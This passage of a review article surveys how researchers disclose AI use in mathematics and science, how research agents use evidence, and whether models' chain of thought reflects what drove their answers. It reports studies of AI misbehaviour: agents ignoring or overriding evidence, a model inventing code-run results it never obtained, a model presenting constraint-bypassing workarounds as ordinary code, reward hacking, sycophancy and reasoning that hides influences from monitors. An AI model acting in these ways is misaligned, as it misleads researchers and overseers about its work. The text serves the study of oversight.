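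Two more results followed in early December. One of two papers from Google DeepMind proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory about the statistics of class groups. According to Radar Digital, a team of agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. GeekRadar reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

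| Result | Exposition | Formal check | Account of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | A write-up | Lean proof | Dates, running times and message counts |
| Case of Cohen–Lenstra | A paper | Computer check of the main theorems | The type of system and Pagano's role |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré | Six papers | Lean proof of the main result | The use of an internal model |
| Erdős problem 728 | A write-up made with ChatGPT | Lean proof | A dated history and one chat |

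In the chat published for problem 728, Sothanaphan turned the Lean proof into readable mathematics. The argument itself came from Barreto's earlier exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three ways to reproduce such a result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the whole process, and reconstructing the argument independently. For Navier–Stokes, anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the formal proof, and experts can attempt to reconstruct the argument. Outsiders cannot rerun the process because OpenAI has not released the model.

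### Whether a checked proof makes the dialogue irrelevant

On one view, the conversation behind a proof doesn't affect whether the result can be trusted. If the kernel accepts the proof and the formal statement is right, the theorem is true, even if the conversation was confused or succeeded by luck. A reader also has to check only the statement, which for problem 124 takes a few lines, while a proof can run to thousands.

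This argument about truth is hard to fault, but it requires someone to read the statement and every definition it uses, and in number theory and geometry those definitions can be long. Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem, could not yet be stated using Lean's main library, which lacked definitions of the two quantities that the conjecture equates. Each new definition can introduce a difference between the formal statement and the intended one.

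The opposing view is that mathematics aims at understanding, and truth is only part of that. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) argues that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to what people collectively understand. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why this difference has become pressing. Progress on one goal of mathematics used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could treat one or two goals as stand-ins for the rest. If they use AI to pursue those one or two too hard, the others may no longer advance with them. For example, a person who proved a theorem normally came to understand why it was true, but a person who receives the proof as a Lean file may not.

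Understanding the proof of problem 728 helped people find connections that Lean's certification of the answer had not revealed. Sothanaphan's account explains the idea behind the proof and matches each lemma to the corresponding part of the Lean file. AI systems solved problems 729 and 401 a few days after 728, and people then noticed that changes to the argument for 728 would settle both. Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three. Forum participants also consulted Carl Pomerance, who had studied similar questions, and he found that extending his own earlier method gave very similar results.

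This is a good reason to write a human account of the proof, but not yet a reason to publish the dialogue. Sothanaphan's write-up is readable and faithful to the Lean proof, and mathematicians can learn from it even though it does not try to reproduce how GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument. The model's own prose may be a poor substitute for such a write-up. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Tao describes ChatGPT's raw proof of another Erdős problem as "quite poor" and says that an expert had to sift through it to understand it.

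A dialogue can still teach the person taking part in it. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose convincing proof about composite materials relied on a property it had not justified. When an expert asked the agent to prove the property, it failed, and the expert realized that the property was deeper than it looked. The expert then suggested several tools without knowing whether they would work, and the agent succeeded with one of them. Readers of the finished proof would not learn which step had been hard.

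### Credit, originality and the case for publishing prompts

The dialogue matters more for establishing where an idea came from. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a published argument from its training data without citing it. They searched Aletheia's traces to check that it had not looked up four solutions that turned out to exist already. Such a search can reveal copying during a run, but a model that looked nothing up may still have learned the argument in training.

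The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. In a statement quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. By his account, the first prompt was sent after news of his work had reached the company. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI says it began work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle who deserves credit. Dated prompts could confirm when OpenAI's work began, but only records of the training data could show whether the model was trained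 on the sessions.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, October 2026) surveys how much researchers disclose in information theory, the study of the limits of communication and data compression. It considers four stages: formulating the problem, finding the solution, verifying it and explaining it to people. Its table has 24 entries, chosen as illustrations. People had formulated or selected the question in every case. For 11 entries, the public record had too little detail to classify how the researchers had worked with AI. For nine, it did not show who or what had checked the reasoning. Seven of the 24 had formal verification.

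In one case, agents developed and reviewed a proof about the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes bits, and they also drafted the paper. Its author wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. The numerical calculations in the proof came with rigorous certificates, but Tian and Narayanan call the result provisional because they infer that nobody had completely checked the reasoning connecting those calculations to the theorem.

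They recommend that papers disclose what AI did at each stage, report checks of reasoning separately from checks of computation, and explain the ideas for human readers. They advise against assigning percentages of credit, because the percentages would differ depending on whether they were based on time spent, length of text or importance. Jiang and colleagues also want records of human interventions, computing resources and software versions. Feng and colleagues committed to releasing Aletheia's unedited outputs and published its failures because claims that AI accelerates mathematics often rest on successes alone.

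Publishing everything would not by itself inform anyone, because a person reading 2.7 million messages at ten seconds each would need more than 300 days without sleep. Tian and Narayanan therefore propose a complete record that machines can search and a shorter account for people. They consider making sure that the account matches the record an important challenge.

Useful disclosure of AI use can also be brief. Van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) state in the abstract of *Optimal Bounds for an Erdős Problem on Matching Integers to Distinct Multiples* that ChatGPT proposed the strategy, Aristotle made the argument rigorous and verified it in Lean, and people wrote all of the final text.

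## Studies of how research agents use evidence

A reader can accept a Lean proof without knowing how the model found it, because Lean checks the proof. Most scientific conclusions can't be checked this way, so a reader needs to know whether the agent ran suitable tests and took the results into account. Some researchers have examined agents' traces to find out. Others have changed the data to see whether the agent's conclusion changes.

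### Labelling the steps in a trace

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks followed a set procedure, such as building a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to identify something hidden, such as the metal ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights.

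To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers had a model turn traces into graphs. The model labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments, and linked related steps. A commitment means sticking to an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support. An "update" link from an old hypothesis to a new one shows a change of mind.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra, which show, among other things, how many hydrogen atoms produce each signal.

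| What the agent did | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed that the molecule was an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| Simulated the spectrum of that ester | Test | Tests the hypothesis |
| Got a signal from six hydrogens, where the real spectrum had three | Evidence | Result of the test |
| Wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgement | Contradicts the hypothesis |
| Submitted the isopropyl ester | Commitment | No update |

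The agent dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error. In another trace, it obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, then guessed at structures without consulting the list.

Ríos-García and colleagues searched the graphs for such patterns. In 68 per cent of traces, the agent left some evidence unused. In 71 per cent it never updated a hypothesis, and in 26 per cent it revised a hypothesis after finding evidence against it. Only 7 per cent contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

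These percentages come from a sample of the 25,000 runs (626 traces, according to the appendix), and only from agents that wrote out their reasoning between actions. The three models also differed considerably.

| Share of traces (per cent) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence unused | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| No hypothesis updated | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |

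(The appendix also gives some conflicting figures in its text. The ones here come from its detailed table, which is closer to the overall results.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the worst figure for unused evidence and the best for revision. This may be partly because it made the most tool calls, and a single unused result is enough to count against a trace. If an agent overlooked 5 per cent of its results at random, a trace with five results would have a 23 per cent chance of containing an unused one, and a trace with 20 results would have a 64 per cent chance. The labelling rules also treat every tool response as evidence, which may include routine messages that need no follow-up. This could help explain why unused evidence was more common in set procedures (82 per cent) than in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses (60 per cent).

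An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to update it, so the 71 per cent figure is not an error rate. The 26 per cent figure has the same limitation, because some agents never encountered evidence that refuted their hypothesis.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, produced them. It read 20 messages at a time, with some overlap, so it could miss a link between a result and a much later step that used it. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels and links. But they seem mainly to have judged the links the model had drawn, so they may not have caught missing links, which can cause a result to be counted as unused.

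Ríos-García and colleagues blame the models rather than the software around them. In their analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation, and the choice between two agent designs accounted for 1.5 per cent. Both designs were simple, so a stricter procedure might still help.

They also started new runs from partway through old ones. In the two chemistry domains that depended most on testing hypotheses, starting from the early steps of a successful run helped little, while starting from the late steps of a failed run cut the success rate to 12 per cent or less. An agent that inherits a bad line of reasoning rarely recovers, so a researcher who finds a serious mistake late in a run may do better to restart from an earlier point.

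### Why decisive evidence goes unused

On a real research problem, nobody may know whether an overlooked result mattered. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* by using simulated organisms. Each was a network of 20 genes with one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could run up to 31 experiments. It then had to name the fault, and then find a change that would make the organism healthy.

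Agents were better at curing the organisms than at diagnosing them. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but diagnosed only 55 per cent of them. An agent can cure an organism without identifying its fault, because a change elsewhere in the network can compensate for it. A researcher who judged the agent only by its cures would therefore have no reason to doubt its explanations.

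The researchers could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other possible faults. In 91 per cent of sessions where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one, but they named the right fault in only 30 per cent of the sessions where they did so. They usually had plenty of time to use the result, with a median of 16 experiments still to come.

To find out what went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the complete records of 43 sessions. In one version, each record came with two possible faults and the result expected from every experiment under each fault. The models chose the correct fault in 88 to 100 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the expected results but kept the two faults, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent.

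The models could therefore find the decisive result and interpret it, but they often could not work out what each explanation predicted. When a model appears to ignore evidence in a trace, it may sometimes have failed to work out what the evidence meant. This suggests asking an agent to write down what each rival explanation predicts before it runs an experiment. The predictions may be wrong, but a specialist can check them one at a time.

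Agents also fail to act on problems they have recognised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of long tasks in general, found that 68 failed runs (72 per cent) contained evidence against the agent's mistake before its effects appeared. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

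*Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 traces of agents working on open scientific problems and similarly found that agents that recognised an unmet requirement sometimes documented the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. Documenting the shortfall is more useful to a researcher than leaving it unreported, provided that she reads the note.

### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

An agent can run a sensible analysis and still take its answer from memory. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data behind 18 multiple-choice questions in single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. They made three altered versions of each dataset and gave the agent the same prompt every time.

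One question asks for the gene that researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The expected answer is PECAM1, and PAX7 is one of the wrong options.

| Version | Change to the data | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Cells and genes shuffled, cells and donors renamed | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None |
| Reversed | Values for PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 |

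For every question, Zhang and Li confirmed the effect of each edit with a statistic they had chosen beforehand. In the neutral version, where the evidence stayed the same, answers varied very little, and no more than between two runs on the original data.

When PECAM1 was missing, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". All 16 runs on this version gave that answer, and the model wrote in only three of them that the data could not settle the question. With the values swapped, five of 16 runs changed to PAX7.

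Three Claude models averaged 95 per cent over all 18 questions with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. After a withdrawal, they stated in 35 per cent of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but still gave the original answer in 84 per cent of those runs. After a reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

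Zhang and Li combine these tests into a stricter score. An answer counts only if it is correct on the original data, follows the reversal, and either changes after the withdrawal or comes with a statement that the data are insufficient. The Claude models' average falls from 95 to 41 per cent. Sonnet 5 answers every original question correctly but scores 31 per cent on the stricter measure, below the weaker Haiku 4.5, which falls from 87 to 56 per cent.

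The multiple-choice format explains part of the result, because it gave agents no way to decline. When Zhang and Li added an option saying the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57 per cent of withdrawal runs and never on the original data. Their credit for the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77 to 31 per cent. Many of the agents that kept their answers had evidently recognised the gap but had no option for reporting it. A researcher who asks "Which gene is it?" may create the same problem, and could avoid it by adding that "the data do not show this" is an acceptable reply.

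The extra option helped much less with reversals, since reversed data do support an answer. Prior knowledge seems to be the main obstacle there. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, about what guessing would give, while accuracy with data barely changed. The models followed the reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent with the real names, so they had been able to analyse the data even when the names were visible.

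Trusting prior knowledge over one dataset can be good science. If a file shows a famous marker gene in the wrong cells, a mislabelled column may be a better explanation than an error in the textbooks. Sonnet 5 reasoned this way about RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, after the researchers had moved its activity to the cones in the data. It wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and chose rods based on known biology. However, most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it in only 67 per cent of runs.

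*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) uses the philosophical term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. In the paper's example, the agent's conclusion happens to be correct, as PECAM1 is.

The remark about the missing gene was legible and true, but it did not determine the conclusion. This matters for transparency because a reader who saw only the answer would take it for a finding from the data, and would have to read the remark to learn that the answer came from elsewhere.

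Reading the trace is not enough if the reader mainly checks the answer. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, condensed traces and the expected answers, but did not tell it that they had edited the data. When one run followed a reversal and another did not, the judge scored the first higher only about 12 per cent of the time. This rate rose to about 82 per cent after they told the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis did not support.

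The study covers only 18 questions from one field, each with a short analysis and a known answer. On an open problem, a model has less to recall, so prior knowledge may influence it less. That influence could also be harder to notice, because there is no known answer to check against.

### A protocol that ties beliefs to evidence

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, respond to the labelled-trace study with a set of tools called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Instead of leaving hypotheses scattered through a long trace, the agent must enter each one in a register. An entry contains:

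- the hypothesis in ordinary language and an observation that it predicts
- the agent's belief, stated as a probability that the hypothesis is true
- its status: proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant
- any earlier hypotheses from which the agent developed it
- a dated log of every piece of evidence, change of belief and change of status

The agent can change a belief only by attaching evidence and writing a reason, and nobody can overwrite an old entry. If the evidence comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. The software marks a hypothesis as supported only if the belief is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2.

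One study tested its protocol on questions in materials science. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to find out which crystal structures a particular simulation model favoured for a family of compounds, and explain the pattern. In one project, the agent gave a probability of 0.50 to the hypothesis that an electronic effect was responsible. After tests, it lowered the probability to 0.14 and marked the hypothesis as refuted. It then tested a refined version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18. The probability of another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and that hypothesis became part of the final explanation. A researcher can read this history directly from the register.

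Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs that used the protocol with three runs by an agent that planned its work but lacked the protocol. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent recorded a change of belief after new evidence 78 per cent of the time. The comparison is partly circular, because the protocol provides a tool for recording beliefs and the analysis counts uses of that tool. The planning agent may have updated its beliefs without recording the change. The trial also did not measure whether the protocol made the agent's conclusions more accurate.

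Weaker models did not always keep the register up to date. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36 per cent of its hypotheses unresolved. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of them.

### Whether a required record is a true one

The register guarantees that an entry exists and that nobody has altered it since the agent wrote it, but not that the entry was right in the first place. The agent chooses which results to attach, certifies its own evidence and picks the new probability.

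In one example from the paper, a single piece of evidence lowered the belief in a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. The odds fell from 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 to 0.16/0.84 = 0.19. By Bayes' rule, this change is correct only if the evidence was about 0.54/0.19 = 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The agent has to give a reason for the new figure but does not have to state or defend this ratio. An agent that had already decided to reject the hypothesis could choose 0.16 because it is below the threshold.

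Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported, which may be a warning sign. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good ideas, or may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) told models how probable each experimental result was under each hypothesis. With reasoning turned on, recent models calculated the updated probability of each hypothesis almost exactly in simple cases. Harder cases required a simulation, and models without a tool for running code reported output from simulations they had not run. With the tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well as an ideal calculation. In real research nobody supplies the probabilities, so a model has to work out what each hypothesis predicts, and the models studied by Gogleva and colleagues failed at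 that step.

The protocol still makes a false account easier to catch. A reader can ask whether a particular simulation supports a particular change of belief, a much more specific question than whether the agent reasoned well. The reader can also compare the register with the full trace to find results the agent left out. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a program or an independent agent check the evidence.

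Other systems limit what the agent can confirm on its own. In *EvoBelief* (2026), a hypothesis counts as validated only after a later, independent occurrence supports it, so the episode that suggested it cannot also confirm it. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent that expresses its hypotheses as causal models a computer can run. Running the models produces the predictions, so the agent has less freedom to reinterpret them after seeing the result.

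### What a trace can show

A trace records what an agent wrote and did, but not the computation inside the model that led from one message to the next. It is strongest as a record of actions. If the agent never opened a file, for instance, its answer did not come from that file. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) uses actions to infer what an agent treats as settled. If an agent starts writing up a result before any test has confirmed it, that action shows that the agent is treating an unconfirmed result as settled, even if its prose does not.

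If the agent did open the file and gave the right answer, readers often cannot tell from the trace whether the answer came from the data or from memory. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could produce identical traces on the original data even though only one would change its answer if the data changed. The same limit applies to the evidence that Ríos-García and colleagues count as unused, since a result may influence a model's next step even if the text never mentions it.

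Written reasoning can also omit what drove an answer, and experiments on chains of thought have tested this directly. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) adds that traces are usually too long for people to review, and that whether readers catch the errors in shorter accounts is a separate question.

A researcher can avoid some of these limits by repeating the test on her own problem. She can delete the column that should matter most, or swap the labels of two groups, and give the agent the same request in a new conversation. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably did not depend on the data she changed. Repeating the analysis is quick when it takes a minute, as most of those in Zhang and Li's study did, but much slower when a run takes 12 hours.

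## Experiments on whether written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A researcher who reads a model's chain of thought can see the reasons it wrote down, but not whether something else decided the answer. Experimenters therefore add an influence themselves, so that they know at least one thing that affected the answer and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

### Planting a hint in the question

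Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about an enzyme and chooses B. The experimenter asks again in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor of biochemistry favours D. The model now chooses D, and its reasoning discusses the enzyme's shape but never mentions the professor. Nothing else in the question changed, so the professor's opinion probably caused the switch, and the reasoning is unfaithful because it leaves this out. If the model had written that it was deferring to the professor, the reasoning would count as faithful even if D were wrong.

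The usual measure is a fraction:

faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

If 100 of 500 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 40 of those 100, the rate is 40 per cent. The other 400 are excluded because the hint had no visible effect on them.

The best-known early result comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

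Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, some released in early 2026. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with no clear relation to model size.

The higher average does not show that models have improved, because DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and its acknowledgement rate was 39 per cent in one and 74.8 per cent in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The judging method can change the rate greatly, as his own two methods show.

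| What the hint claimed | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by phrase search, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

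(Faithfulness rate in per cent.)

Both columns describe the same answers. The phrase search accepts any reasoning that mentions the professor's view, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model mentions the professor's view, writes that it will solve the problem itself and then answers D, its reasoning may pass the phrase search but fail Claude Sonnet 4's check.

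Claude Sonnet 4 judged that models were least open about a hint claiming they had given the same answer before. Ordinary long conversations resemble that hint because they contain the model's earlier answers, which Laban and colleagues found models rely on too much.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. He cites tests by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Many influences on a research agent are helpful, such as a good review article or a researcher's correct hunch, so tests with misleading hints may overestimate how often models would acknowledge their influences in a laboratory.

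### Switches that happen by chance

A model's answer can also change by chance. Young asked each question once without a hint and once with each hint. A model that switches at random to one of the other three options will pick the hinted one a third of the time. The hint did not influence such a switch, so the model has no influence to acknowledge, but the switch still lowers the faithfulness rate.

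*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) addresses this by collecting 30 answers with the planted change, such as a hint, and 30 without it. If the hinted answer appears 18 times with the hint and 6 times without it, the hint accounts for about 12 of the 18, and the reasoning behind the other six should not be expected to mention it.

Even results based on 30 answers can be wrong. In one OpenAI test, reasoning seemed to become less informative late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the apparent drop to questions on which the planted change had little or no real effect, and they now use a stricter filter that marks those results as too unreliable to report.

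### Tests without planted hints

Reasoning can also be unfaithful when no artificial hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments each time. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether river B is longer than river A. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and something other than the stated facts probably produced both answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but still sometimes failed.

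Anthropic has said that hint tests no longer work well on its newer models because they seldom follow the hints, although not everyone agrees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, instead uses ratings from about 4,100 automated investigations. It defines unfaithful thinking as reasoning that would surprise, in some important way, someone who had seen only the model's visible output. On this measure, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The rating compares the reasoning with the output but does not check either against what caused the answer, so a model that omitted the same influence from both would score well.

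Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short text descriptions. In one coding chat, an early version of Mythos 5.1 had no way to run code, yet it reported that one of its two game strategies had won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions at that point indicated the model had run nothing and was making up a summary. This evidence goes further than the false reports of checking that Schwartz caught, because it suggests the model's internal state carried the information that the report was false. However, Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results cannot show how often this happens. The descriptions are also model output and may be wrong. A reader could have caught this false report from the trace, which contained no run.

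### Why hard problems make reasoning more informative

A model can choose D because "the professor said D" without writing that reason down, but it may need to write out the steps of a long calculation. To multiply 347 by 86, for example, it might write 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then add them to get 29,842. If it cannot do all this in one step, it needs the written partial results, so an error in one of them probably explains a wrong total.

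*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that on a sufficiently difficult task, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation. It also warns that this may not last, since developers could build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, likewise call the opportunity to read models' reasoning "new and fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

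Researchers can test the argument by editing the written reasoning. If they change 2,082 to 2,092 and the model continues to 29,852, its answer depended at least partly on the written step. If it still gives 29,842, it got the total some other way. Young describes earlier experiments on Claude models that shortened the reasoning or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

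The argument covers only the steps a model needs to write down, so the text may omit other things that affected the answer. For example, a model could work through a long derivation in writing but have chosen its starting assumption because the user seemed to favour it.

Written reasoning can also be useful when it is incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. Anyone who knows that fact can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI therefore measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually a second model, can predict something about a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see.

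OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 such tests. In some, the monitor must judge whether a planted change affected the answer. In others, the problem has few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

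The score is essentially the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores 0.

In almost every test, monitors did substantially better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a similarly capable larger model that reasoned briefly, although it needed more computation. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, the older model GPT-4o detected a much stronger model's reward hacking during training by reading its reasoning.

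The exception was a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Monitors did very poorly on it, which matters to anyone who discusses ideas with a model. Young's low rates for hints about an expert's opinion and the model's own earlier answer fit this result. Both studies suggest that written reasoning is least informative about the influence of other people's views and the model's own earlier statements.

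### A decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the difference arises because Astra writes less before answering, and sometimes almost nothing. On several tests, the gap mostly disappeared when both models wrote at similar length.

It persisted on a set of health questions in which a planted change shifted Astra's answers. Astra's reasoning often gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", with no sign of the change. But its final answers on the same questions mentioned the change more often than Sol's did. A scientist would therefore be better informed by Astra than by Sol when reading only the answer, but worse informed when reading the reasoning.

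On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly described its workaround as bypassing a constraint.

Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and this is the change most relevant to the case for optimism. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times longer, measured by how long they take a human. Problems that models once could solve only by writing out their steps may no longer require it. Scientific problems that take a specialist days are probably still well beyond this limit, but Astra may be able to make the small judgements within them, such as which of two hypotheses looks better, without written reasoning.

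### What training can do to written reasoning

Models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which they make many attempts at a problem, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the answer, training improves the reasoning only as far as that helps produce good answers. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the model can also raise its score by writing reasoning that looks better.

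Suppose two attempts reach the same correct result by guessing a constant. One includes the sentence "I am guessing this constant", and the other presents the guess as a derivation. A grader that rewards rigorous-looking work will score the second higher. After enough training on such grades, the model may guess as often as before but stop labeling its guesses, and its reasoning will look more careful.

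Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI aims to avoid such strong pressure. Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought for Claude Opus 4.5. Both companies have nevertheless trained on the chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected graders scored 1.5 per cent of training attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed reasoning in about 8 per cent of attempts for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that this error went unnoticed for a long time.

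These accidents are the nearest thing to a field test, and OpenAI found no clear harm from them. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The Redwood reviewer considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but it is weaker evidence against a small, specific one. If a model makes a certain admission in one attempt in a thousand and the grader marks down only those attempts, the admission could disappear without noticeably changing the average score.

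Grading can also change a model's reasoning even when the grader doesn't read it. The Redwood review notes that rewarding a certain style of answer has been known to change the reasoning, and that models trained on text from earlier models may inherit those models' habits. Length limits also put pressure on the reasoning, because they reward a model for writing less.

OpenAI's 2025 tests covered two large training runs and found no material loss of monitorability, but Astra showed a substantial loss nine months later. OpenAI is still investigating, and is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of its reasoning. The clearest decline so far therefore seems to have a cause other than such grading. Grading reasoning on how good it looks is still a plausible danger, but nobody has yet shown that it has done much damage in a released model.

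### Reasoning, summaries, answers and later explanations

"Reasoning" can refer to any of several texts that a model can produce about the same decision. The tests above mostly concern the raw chain of thought, but a scientist is more likely to read one of the others.

| Text | When the model writes it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Before the answer | Users of open-weight models; the developer of a closed one |
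| Summary of the reasoning | During or after the reasoning, as a shorter version of it | Users of many closed products |
| Final answer or report | After the reasoning | Everyone |
| Later explanation | When the user asks why | Whoever asks |

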